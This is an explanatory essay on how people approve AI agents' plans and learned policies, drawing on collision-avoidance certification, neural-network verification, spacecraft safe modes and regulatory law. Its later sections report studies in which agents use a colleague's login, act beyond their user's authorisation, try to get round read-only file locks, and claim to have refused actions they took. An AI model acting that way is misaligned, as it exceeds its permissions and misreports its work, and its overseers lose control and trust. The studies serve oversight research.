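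The ratio of 22 to 1 doesn't mean that departures are 22 times as common. People post about what annoys them, and a survey of 73 experienced users found no correlation between how often Reddit users reported a type of failure and how many participants had experienced it. Agents that choose one action at a time are also unlikely to keep following an outdated plan. If more agents ran fixed programs, users would probably complain less about departures and more about failures to adapt. Between January 2025 and June 2026, complaints about agents not following instructions or plans already fell from 31 to 21 per cent of failures reported each month.

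### People who review agents' plans

An enforced plan gives the approver more control, provided the approver notices its flaws. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent during execution, some could do both and some could do neither. Three of the six original plans had flaws.

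Getting involved helped some participants repair flawed plans and mistakes in execution, but it didn't make them better at judging when to trust the agent. Plausible plans misled them. Involvement also took mental effort, lowered participants' confidence in their decisions and sometimes made the plan worse. The agent used GPT-3.5. Current models make far fewer mistakes, but their flawed plans are probably at least as plausible.

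Professionals often review plans quickly too. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten people who use coding agents, nine of them at large software companies. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or just letting them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the code later. One read at most a page before accepting. Another described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. A reviewer who didn't know about the restriction couldn't have found the problem by reading the plan carefully.

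Felder and colleagues then built a tool that lists a plan's assumptions, marks which ones the agent has checked against the code, and hides details that only the agent needs. Sixteen developers tried both the tool and a coding agent's ordinary planning mode. With the tool, they felt more in control but took longer, and a larger share of their changes concerned what the software should do and how to test it.

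It may be hard to tell whether a plan is good by reading it. Oota and colleagues had a language model grade plans for the household tasks, and the grades hardly correlated with success (0.18 at most).

### Can anyone approve 40 branches per task?

Neither He and colleagues nor Felder and colleagues tested people on branching plans. Foerster and colleagues point out that people could inspect their plans before execution, but they didn't have anyone try it. The best available evidence of how hard the plans are to review is therefore their size. At five minutes per branch, 40 branches take more than three hours to review. A person could do one of the tasks, opening a natural products database on a website, in a few minutes. A plan of 213 lines fills about four pages, and one of the professionals stopped after one page.

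So nobody is likely to review such plans properly for everyday tasks. For a database move, though, 100 minutes spent reviewing twenty branches is a small burden compared with losing customers' orders. Approving each action as it comes up is also hard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes signs that this kind of oversight is already under strain. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that an approver has to keep track of the agent's plan, current state and earlier actions, which current interfaces aren't designed to support.

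Approvers could save time by reviewing common routines once. The plan for the natural products task contains two nearly identical blocks of code for dismissing cookie notices, and many other plans contain similar blocks. Approving one whole plan and reusing that approval for later plans would be riskier, because the approver would know little about their exact steps. When Foerster and colleagues' planner wrote several plans for the same task, the plans had almost no complete paths in common, with an average overlap of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

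The approver could also review rules instead of plans and leave the checking to software, though somebody who knows the system would still have to think of the rules. A rule such as "Never close the old database before comparing the copies" takes a few seconds to read, and a model checker can apply it to every plan the company's agents write.

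## Approving a learned policy instead of an explicit plan

A model checker can search a plan for rule violations because the plan is a program with paths to follow. Many AI systems instead use a learned policy, which a computer produces by training or optimisation and which gives an action for every input. A reader of the database plan can see that no branch covers medical records. A learned policy would still give an action for medical records, and the action wouldn't show whether it was based on thousands of similar cases or none.

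Aviation regulators have approved both kinds of system for the same job. Large airliners carry a last-resort device that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb, descend or level off if a collision may be less than a minute away. TCAS II, in wide use since the 1990s, follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up its answers in a table that a computer calculated from a model of how aircraft and pilots behave. The computer didn't learn from examples as a neural network does, but nobody wrote the answers by hand, so regulators faced much the same problem as with a learned policy.

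### Rules that people can read

Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give a simplified version of the TCAS II rules:

1. Project both aircraft forward in straight lines. If they will soon pass too close to each other, the pilots need an instruction.
2. Calculate the results of a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to react. Choose the direction that gives more vertical separation.
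3. In that direction, choose the gentlest instruction that gives enough separation.

Many further rules cover noisy sensors and changes of instruction. A collision that killed 71 people over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002 exposed a gap in them. A controller told the crew of a Tupolev to descend while TCAS was instructing them to climb. They descended, and so did the crew of a Boeing 757, who were following their own TCAS. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), the TCAS version of the time failed to reverse its instructions if two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude. Because the rules were explicit, engineers could state the gap exactly and close it with another rule in version 7.1.

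The effects of hand-written rules are hard to predict, even for people who can read the rules. Katz, Moss and colleagues write that any change can have far-reaching effects on collision risk and the number of alerts, so even small changes need extensive analysis. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) ran 500,000 simulated encounters to check TCAS version 7.1. When both crews followed its instructions, the risk of a near collision was 1.59 per cent of what it would have been without TCAS, compared with 1.61 per cent for the previous version. The approvers therefore relied largely on simulation for their confidence in the rules.

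### How a computer fills in the table

ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, describes an encounter with five variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and the previous instruction. Using so few variables keeps the table from growing as fast as Ginsberg's tables for robots with many sensors. For each combination of values, the table holds a numerical penalty for every possible instruction, including giving no instruction.

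The calculation needs a model of what may happen next, in which pilots react after a random delay and the other aircraft speeds up or slows down at random. It also needs penalties, with a very large one for a collision and small ones for giving, strengthening or reversing an instruction. The computer then uses *dynamic programming*, which starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards.

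Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an instruction carries a penalty of 1. One step before closest approach, two aircraft are dangerously close. Doing nothing leads to a collision 30 per cent of the time, so its average penalty is 300. An instruction to climb reduces the chance to 2 per cent, so its average penalty is 20 + 1 = 21. The average penalty for being in this state is therefore 21, assuming the best choice.

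One step earlier, climbing immediately leaves a 0.1 per cent chance of collision, so its expected penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. Waiting carries no penalty unless the aircraft drift into the dangerous state. If the chance of that is 50 per cent, the expected penalty for waiting is 10.5, and the pilot should climb now. If it is 5 per cent, the expected penalty is about 1, and the system should stay silent. The computer repeats this comparison for every state at every earlier step.

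ACAS X can't determine its exact state in flight, so it uses a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state. It averages the table's costs, weighted by these probabilities, adds costs for factors the table omits, such as descending close to the ground, and selects the instruction with the lowest total cost.

Such tables can obscure the limits of a policy's competence. In an example by Katz, Moss and colleagues, one region covers situations where a collision is imminent and neither climbing nor descending can prevent it. Because an instruction incurs a penalty and would achieve nothing there, the best entry is "no advisory", the same entry the table has for an empty sky.

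### How regulators gained confidence

Nobody could approve the table by reading its entries. Regulators and developers instead examined the model, the costs and, above all, the results.

*What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023), a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, explains that developers at first assigned costs only to near collisions and to certain instructions. They added many more after seeing how the system behaved in simulations, and the tuning took 15 months. The table is therefore optimal only for the costs that people adjusted until they were satisfied with the system's behaviour.

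To make the simulations realistic, researchers fitted a statistical model to nine months of radar tracks from much of the United States, so that it could generate new encounters. But near collisions are so rare that random simulation can miss important ones. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to search for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a near collision. They also searched for encounters that ACAS X handled badly and TCAS handled well, and reported their findings to the developers.

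Flight tests followed, with 279 scripted encounters and later nine months of flying around the United States. The tests led to changes in the alerts and the tracking software. Whenever either system gives an instruction in service, it also broadcasts a report that regulators and researchers can collect to look for problems.

The International Civil Aviation Organization has accepted ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS II since November 2022. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022) cites simulations in which ACAS Xa reduced the probability of a near collision by about 20 per cent. ACAS Xa has been allowed in European airspace since March 2025, but EUROCONTROL wrote the following month that it was unclear when the first equipped aircraft would fly there.

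### Was the table safer than the rules?

The most detailed comparison, EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), used simulated European encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours.

| Measure | ACAS Xa compared with TCAS II version 7.1 |
|---|---|
| Safety benefit when both crews obey | 16 to 24% greater |
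| Safety benefit when one crew doesn't | About 47% greater |
| Number of instructions | About 60% lower |
| Very close encounters that lead to an instruction | 85%, compared with 97% |

TCAS II did slightly better between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. The very close encounters without an instruction all involved aircraft converging very slowly, and the simulations showed no harm from the lack of one. Even so, a pilot who gets no instruction as another aircraft passes close by can't look up a rule that explains why. EUROCONTROL recommended warning pilots about this in training.

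The Dutch study simulated sensor errors and differences between pilots directly, whereas earlier validation studies mostly adjusted their results for them afterwards. It found that adjusting afterwards often underestimated the probability of near collisions, and that the error was consistently larger for ACAS Xa. The real advantage of ACAS Xa may therefore be smaller than officially reported.

Whether pilots respond affects the risk much more than the choice of system does. Katz, Moss and colleagues report that TCAS cuts the risk to about 12.5 per cent of the original (a factor of 8) if one aircraft has it, and to about 1.6 per cent (a factor of 62) if both have it and both crews obey. In a survey of 3,800 pilots, crews did not follow about 11 per cent of instructions. If one crew always obeys and the other ignores 11 per cent of instructions, the remaining risk is 0.89 × 1.6 + 0.11 × 12.5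 = 2.8 per cent, assuming that an aircraft whose crew ignores TCAS is no better off than one without it. About half of this comes from the ignored instructions, which an approver who looked only at the policy would miss.

### Proving things about neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also order turns. Its table for turns took up more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it in less than three megabytes. A table has a finite number of entries, but a network also gives answers for all the values between them and for values outside its training range. The networks were trained on intruders flying at up to 1,200 feet per second, but would still rank the five possible instructions for an intruder flying at 3,000. Software can easily reject a speed of 3,000, but it's much harder to detect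 an unfamiliar combination of ordinary values.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a way to prove statements about such networks. Each network has 300 units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For any given combination of units passing numbers on, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to check, but there are 2^300 combinations (about 2 × 10^90). Reluplex puts off deciding about each unit for as long as possible, and often deciding about 10 per cent of the units settled the rest.

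The researchers tested ten properties. In the networks' scoring, the lowest score marks the best instruction.

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 ran out of time |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
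| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never answers "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | All proved |
| Consistent answers in particular situations (six properties) | 1 for each | 4 proved, 1 violated, 1 ran out of time |

The 35 violations turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous instruction, even when the intruder is far away, so the property was too strict in these cases. The other violation was a real disagreement with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

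None of these properties guarantees that the aircraft won't collide, because each concerns a single answer, while a collision depends on a series of answers and on how the aircraft moves between them. Bak and Tran (2022) examined the whole series in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They started from all possible near collisions and calculated backwards, second by second, which earlier positions and instructions could have led there. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid to keep the number of cases finite.

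Even assuming perfect sensors, immediate obedience and an intruder that flies straight, they found encounters in which the original, unrounded networks steered the aircraft into a near collision. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they could prove the rounded version safe. The networks were an early prototype, so this result doesn't show that the approved systems are unsafe. It does show that an approver could have had over a hundred correct proofs about a policy that was still unsafe.

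Verification has advanced since then. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 tools on tasks that included the ACAS Xu networks, image classifiers and a vision transformer. A typical task is to prove that a classifier gives the same answer if every pixel changes slightly. A correct result earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. They still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. Computer arithmetic adds to the difficulty, because many tools treat numbers as exact while real networks round them. A violation very close to the boundary between two answers can appear or disappear depending on the software that runs the network.

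### Replacing the network with a decision tree

Instead of proving things about a network, designers can extract a decision tree from it and have people approve the tree. The best-known method, VIPER, comes from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). As *MAVIPER* (2022) explains, it repeats these steps:

1. Let the current tree act, and record the situations it gets into.
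2. Ask the network what it would have done in each one, and add the answers to the training data.
3. Sample the data so that situations where a bad choice would be costly appear more often.
4. Train a new tree on the sample.

At the end, VIPER keeps the best tree. The weight in step 3 is the difference in value between the best and worst actions in a situation. If the best is worth 100, the weight is 1 when the worst is worth 99 and 100 when the worst is worth 0. A tree for collision avoidance would therefore learn mostly from close encounters, where the choice of action matters.

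VIPER produced a tree that provably never loses at a simple version of the video game Pong, and another that provably keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. These trees performed as well as the networks they came from. But the tasks involve only a few variables, and harder tasks need bigger trees. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that software can trace any decision through a deep VIPER tree, but a person can't follow the calculation unaided. Smaller trees usually perform worse, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER doesn't produce the best-performing tree of a given size.

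The loss of accuracy is most serious if the network still makes the decisions and the tree only explains them. If the two agree on 99 per cent of decisions and the network makes 1,000 a day, then about ten times a day the network departs from what the approver read. If the tree makes the decisions, those disagreements matter only where they worsen the tree's performance.

### Surrounding the policy with a backup controller

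A third option is to leave the policy unexplained and limit the harm it can do. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, a complex controller normally runs the system. A monitor watches the system's state and switches control to a simple, verified backup controller before it is too late for the backup to prevent an accident.

Suppose a learned policy drives a delivery robot at 2 metres per second, and the brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second. The stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*) = 2 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can cover another 0.2 metres between checks, so the backup must brake when an obstacle is 2.2 metres away. At 4 metres per second, it must brake at 8.4 metres.

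The approver now only needs to check the formula, the brakes and the distance sensor, not how the policy chooses its route. The guarantee fails if the floor is wet or the obstacle is moving towards the robot, because the formula allows for neither. A cautious monitor makes the robot stop when it doesn't need to. The design also requires an action known to be safe. A robot can brake, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and the database agent can't safely halt just after step 8.

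### Approving changes before anyone makes them

All these methods assess a policy at one moment, but developers often retrain AI systems after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI submit a *predetermined change control plan* with their application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one.

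FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts, which the table illustrates with hypothetical software that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays.

| Required part | Example |
|---|---|
| Description of the planned changes | Retrain the software to work with new models of X-ray machine |
| Method for developing, validating and introducing them | Collect 2,000 new images; release the new version only if it finds at least 92% of cases in a separate test; otherwise keep the old one |
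| Assessment of their impact | Results on older machines could get worse, so test those too |

This closely resembles a contingency branch. New machines are the trigger, retraining is the action, and the test sets the stopping point. If the manufacturer wanted the software to look for tumours as well, the plan wouldn't cover that change. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission.

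The approver has to check the method for loopholes. Suppose a version that ought to fail has a 5 per cent chance of passing the test by luck. If the manufacturer tries 20 such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data. A rule that each version may be at most one percentage point worse than the last would allow a loss of ten points over ten updates. Comparing every version with the one the FDA first approved prevents this.

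The FDA published its draft guidance on predetermined change control plans in April 2023 and the first final version in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). It had already accepted such a plan in February 2020, for software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. This shows that a regulator can approve changes in advance, but there is little published evidence on whether the later updates were safe.

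### What approving a language-model agent amounts to

An agent based on a language model usually comes with a prose description and test results. The description might be that the agent protects customers' data and asks when it is unsure. Although this is worded like a rule, it describes the behavior the developers were aiming for, which training may not have produced. A rule in TCAS, by contrast, is part of the program that runs, so the system follows it.

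Approving a learned policy has to rely more on tests than approving an explicit plan does. If an agent completes 10,000 sampled tasks without a serious mistake, the 3/*n* rule puts its failure rate below 0.03 per cent. At a million tasks a day, that still allows up to 300 serious mistakes a day, and the limit holds only for tasks like those in the sample. EUROCONTROL could base its test encounters for ACAS X on 12 million flight hours of radar data, and pilots don't choose their routes to confuse the system, whereas people do write messages to confuse AI agents. Unlike a lookup table, a language model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

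The other kinds of assurance carry over to different degrees:

| Assurance | Does it carry over to a language-model agent? |
|---|---|
| Reading the rules | Only for the ordinary software around the model |
| Simulating typical cases | Partly, since nobody has an equally good model of what users will ask |
| Searching for likely failures | Yes, and researchers have already applied adaptive stress testing to language models |
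| Formal proof | Not for the model's judgement, because nobody can write "protects customers' data" as a formula about its inputs and outputs |
| Extracting a decision tree | Only for narrow, repeated decisions |
| A backup controller | Yes, where a simple program can recognise danger and a safe action exists |
| Monitoring in service | Yes, if the agent's actions leave a reliable record |
| Approving changes in advance | Yes, if the supplier doesn't change the model outside the plan |

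The most useful of these for an approver don't depend on understanding the model. In the database move, a separate program could hold the only password for closing the old database, and use it only after comparing the two copies itself. The approver can read that program, test it and perhaps prove that it works. The language model still determines whether a customer's message describes a missing record, and for that step the approver can rely only on test results.

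## What the executor should do when no approved branch fits

A default action helps only if the executor notices that no approved branch fits. On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. According to Cruise's recall report, its software then mistook the crash for a side impact, so the taxi followed its response for side impacts and pulled out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet.

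AI agents often carry on after seeing evidence that something is wrong. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on pairs of tasks that differed in one detail. The agent should act in one version and refuse or ask in the other. Sometimes the detail appeared only during the work, for example when two records contradicted each other. In 74 per cent of the failures on those tasks, the agent had already seen the warning sign in a tool's output.

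### A trigger for "none of these"

An approver can't list the events a plan doesn't cover, but can describe what should be true while the plan is working. A "none of these" trigger fires when one of those expectations fails and no other branch applies. The Juno probe has such a trigger. According to Astronomy's *Juno spacecraft resumes full flight operations on its way to Jupiter*, it may enter safe mode if its computer detects that conditions on board "are not as expected".

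The database plan could include two expectations of this kind: every table holds only the kinds of data the plan names, and every branch produces the result the plan predicts. Medical records at step 5 would violate the first. The payment provider's failure at step 9 would violate the second, because requests would keep failing after the return to the old server. The second check comes late, but it stops the agent from continuing down the wrong branch.

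The executor should stop when the expected cost of missing an uncovered event exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm. If *p* is the probability that no approved branch covers the event, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm, it should stop when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a false alarm costs £200 and a miss costs £50,000, the threshold is about 0.4 per cent, so the executor should stop even when it is 99 per cent sure that a branch fits.

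A trigger that sensitive fires often. Suppose the agent makes 500 checks in each move and 1 per cent of them raise a false alarm. Suppose also that one move in twenty contains an uncovered event, and that the trigger catches nine in ten of these events. Over twenty moves, the engineers would receive on average about 100 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, and would probably stop reading the alarms carefully.

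NASA's *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide to design practice at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), gives two remedies for false alarms. As with Apollo's aborts, a severe response needs two independent detections if a faulty sensor could set it off. Entering a fault response by mistake must also not endanger the mission, which limits the harm from false alarms but doesn't make them rarer. Lakdawalla (2007), in *Cassini went into safe mode, but everything is OK*, reported that a cosmic ray had tripped a power switch on the Saturn probe Cassini. Nothing was wrong with the craft, but the safe mode still disrupted the playback of data from a flyby and cancelled the remaining command sequences.

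### Five default actions

Once the executor has recognised an uncovered event, it can do one of five things.

| Default action | When it is safe | When it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Nothing gets worse while the executor waits | An aircraft in flight; the database agent just after step 8 |
| Move to a safe state | The executor can reach a state that will last until help comes | A spacecraft braking into orbit |
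| Ask | Someone qualified can answer in time | A drone that has lost its radio link |
| Use the nearest branch | The branch does no harm if the match is wrong | The Cruise taxi |
| Act from the plan's purpose | The executor understands the purpose and the limits on how to pursue it | An agent that borrows a colleague's login to finish a job |

The last of these has a long military history. US Army orders state the commander's intent, meaning the operation's purpose and intended end state, so that subordinates can act sensibly when the rest of the order no longer fits. Apollo's crews and controllers handled the fifth of problems that no rule covered in much the same way. But all these people had trained together and knew what their organisation would not tolerate.

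An AI agent may understand the purpose but miss the limits. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued real programming sessions with a simulated user who asked the agent to submit some code. The user's login failed, but a colleague's was in a nearby file. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned that "switching accounts might be risky", but it switched anyway and did what the user asked, submitting the code under the colleague's name. The models did this in only 1 to 6 of every 100 sessions, but an approver who relies on a stated purpose should still write down which means are off limits.

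### Spacecraft safe mode

A distant probe can't always wait for instructions when something breaks, but it rarely needs to solve the problem itself. Under NASA's guide, designers give the craft an automatic response only if controllers could not practicably respond or if the fault needs action within two weeks. The general response, called safing, ends the stored command sequence and switches off non-essential equipment. The craft must then stay safe and able to receive commands, typically for two weeks. Protecting the hardware takes priority over receiving commands, which takes priority over sending data.

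Safing works without a diagnosis, so it is useful for faults nobody foresaw. It also leaves the next decision to people, because the spacecraft must not resume the cancelled sequence by itself. However, designers only have to assume one fault at a time, and they usually don't have to protect the spacecraft against errors in its own design.

An executor that falls back to a safe mode loses work. In October 2016 Juno entered safe mode 13 hours before a close pass of Jupiter. Its instruments were off during the pass, so it collected no data, according to Seradata's *NASA Juno mission suffers safe mode control drop out*. JPL's *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode* reports that by its 71st close pass, Juno had unexpectedly entered safe mode four times since reaching Jupiter.

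During a critical event such as entering orbit, the fault response must put completing the event ahead of the spacecraft's safety, the reverse of the usual order. Designers may switch off some fault monitors during the event, and the rule that false alarms must be harmless becomes only a goal. A probe that shut down its engine to await instructions would fly past the planet. Japan's Akatsuki flew past Venus in December 2010 after its engine stopped too early, and it took five years to return.

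An approver can do the same for any plan that has a point where stopping is dangerous. For the database move, the default up to step 7 could be to halt and report. Once the old database is closed, and until the programs are running on the new server, the default could be to reopen the old database and then report.

### Lost links and stopped cars

A drone that loses its control link can't receive new instructions, so its operators program the response before take-off. In the United States, operators of larger drones typically have to give the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a lost-link plan. The drone might fly to a set point, circle while it tries to restore the link, and after a fixed time return home or come down away from people. It can also transmit the code 7400, which signals the lost link to air traffic controllers. If the controllers know where the drone will go, they can clear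 other aircraft out of its way.

A drone's programmed response to losing its control link can fail at the same time as the link. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its link over Maryland, and a software fault kept it from following its programmed procedure. It flew 23 miles, into restricted airspace around Washington, before operators regained control. Even when a drone follows its procedure, the procedure can be wrong for the location. Many small drones climb to a preset height before they fly home, which is usually sensible but dangerous under a bridge.

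Driverless cars have an easier default because they can stop. Standard J3016, from the engineering society SAE International, defines the *minimal risk condition* as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. At level 3 of the standard's six levels of automation, the car may rely on a person in the driving seat to take over. At level 4, it has to reach the condition by itself. Stopping in a motorway lane and stopping on the hard shoulder may both meet the definition, though the risks are very different. The Cruise taxi caused harm while attempting to move to a safer stopping place.

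Asking can also fail when many executors do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. Waymo said the surge of requests had delayed the answers and added to the congestion. An approver who chooses "ask" as the default for a hundred agents should check how many of them a single event could stop.

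### Laws that allow departures in an emergency

Aviation and nuclear law both let the executor break approved rules, but on different terms. Under 14 CFR 91.3(b), the pilot in command may deviate from the general flight rules in an emergency that requires immediate action, but only as far as needed to meet it. The pilot must send a written report only if the FAA asks for one. Under 14 CFR 121.557, however, airline pilots must report any such deviation within ten days of returning to their home base.

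The nuclear clause is narrower. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1982) records that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted 5–0 to publish a proposed version, three years after Three Mile Island. The final rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets a plant depart from its technical specifications, the operating limits in its licence, on two conditions. In the NRC's summary, the action must be immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and no permitted action that gives adequate or equivalent protection can be "immediately apparent". Operators therefore have to prove only that they couldn't see such a permitted action in the time they had, even if one existed.

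Paragraph (y) requires at least a licensed senior operator to approve the departure beforehand. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* clarifies that this is the minimum rank, so someone more senior may also approve it. The plant must notify the commission immediately and, according to the NRC, send a written report within 60 days. *Facility licensee requirements*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), repeats the clause almost word for word for plants licensed under the newer Part 53.

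When there is no emergency, the plant has to ask the NRC before departing from a limit. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes how the commission can decide not to enforce a limit when obeying it would force a shutdown that does nothing for safety.

Neither agency seems to publish figures on how often people use these powers. A researcher could count the nuclear cases from the reports, but many private pilots' deviations probably leave no record. It is therefore hard to say whether people use these powers too readily or too rarely.

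### Who decides what the contract leaves open

These clauses settle who decides, but not what to do. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, 1986) offers a theory of why that matters. No practical contract covers every event, so somebody must hold the *residual right of control*, the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. In this theory, owning an asset means holding that right over it. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and John Moore, 1990) extended the theory to larger groups of people and assets.

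Who holds the right to decide when the contract is silent affects how well each side prepares. Suppose a contractor hired to move a company's database could spend £30,000 preparing for data formats that the contract doesn't mention, which would later save £50,000. If the company owns the migration software and can refuse changes to it, the contractor has to bargain for a share of the saving. An even split would give it £25,000, less than the preparation would cost, so it doesn't prepare. If the contractor owns the software, it keeps the £50,000 and prepares, but the company then has to bargain and has less reason to spend money on documenting its data. The right should go to the side whose preparation matters more.

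Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected in 1999 that the theory hadn't explained why contracts leave such gaps. People who can't describe future events may still foresee what those events would be worth to them, and could in principle write a contract in terms of those values. Hart and Moore replied that such contracts can lose their value if the parties are free to renegotiate. Philippe Aghion and Tirole had argued in 1997 that whoever has the formal right to decide will often follow the advice of whoever has the information. This applies directly to approvers. An engineer who receives a question from the database agent at 3 a.m. will probably accept what the agent suggests.

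Computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield applied the theory to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). They compared an AI system's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour, to an incomplete contract. A robot that earns reward only for carrying boxes will knock over a vase in its path. A human worker would walk round it even if the employment contract didn't mention vases, because law and custom supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that AI systems need a way to fill gaps as people do, for instance by predicting how a community would judge an action.

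The analogy has limits. The contractor prepares because it keeps the £50,000, but an AI agent keeps nothing, so giving it more rights does not make it prepare better. It also can't lose a lawsuit or its savings. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that economists assume the person doing the work has separate interests, which the right incentives can align. With AI, they argue, the danger is that an agent has acquired dispositions that differ from what its user wants. They propose setting out, before the agent starts, rules, values and conditions for calling in a human, and revising them after each run.

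Language models have also changed the problem since 2019. Their training data includes a great deal about law and custom, so they could presumably describe the right thing to do about the vase, but they might not do it.

### Do AI agents stop and ask?

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) had ten models judge whether an agent should take a proposed action or check with the user, and then carry out the same tasks with tools. Every model chose to ask less often when carrying out the tasks than when judging them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5 per cent of its judgements but asked the user in only 4.2 per cent of its runs. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but an approver shouldn't rely on an agent's answers about what it would do.

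Agents also exceed their authority in ordinary work. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned 44 real cases into 286 tasks and ran each with four models in several set-ups. The agent did something its user had not authorised in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for the others. Asking may have prevented some violations, or the agents may have asked more often in tasks and with models that were safer anyway.

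In Liu and colleagues' test, the best model handled both versions of a task correctly in 59.5 per cent of pairs. On average, models passed 80.6 per cent of the tasks where they should act and 59.1 per cent of those where they should not. They did best when a necessary tool was missing and worst when the evidence conflicted. This is a concern for events that no approved branch covers, because they often look like conflicting evidence. In 2.6 per cent of the runs where it should have held back, the agent took the action and then said it had refused. Stronger models have appeared since, but scores in the test did not rise reliably from one model generation to the next.

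Many gaps in a plan are invisible until the work starts. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid necessary facts or planted contradictions in 300 programming and database tasks for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Models solved 75 to 89 per cent of the tasks when they had all the information, but 4 to 24 per cent when they had to work out what to ask. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61 per cent of the gaps when it could explore the database but only 11 per cent from the written task alone. A smaller model improved after training that rewarded it for finding gaps with few wasted questions, so agents can learn this skill.

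Explicit rules help a great deal. When a written rule settled whether to act or ask, the three models that Pochampally tested were right 97 to 100 per cent of the time. In a test by Lim and Neo, the file an agent needed to change was read-only. Without a rule, three models tried to get round the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, usually treating the lock as a fault to repair. Once the project's instructions prohibited this, two models made no attempts, but Kimi K3 still tried in 13 sessions. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate for the other two could still be as high as 3 per cent.

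An approver should write into the plan how to tell that no approved branch fits and what the agent should do by default when that happens, and have separate software enforce as much of this as it can. The case for a clause that lets the agent depart from the plan whenever it judges that there is an emergency is much weaker, because an agent that sees a locked file as a fault might just as easily see a delay as an emergency.

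*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a rule that software could partly enforce. The agent must go to a human if its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a budget. The first condition is the weakest because, unlike the other two, it depends on the agent's confidence, and an agent that has mistaken an uncovered event for a familiar one will be confident.

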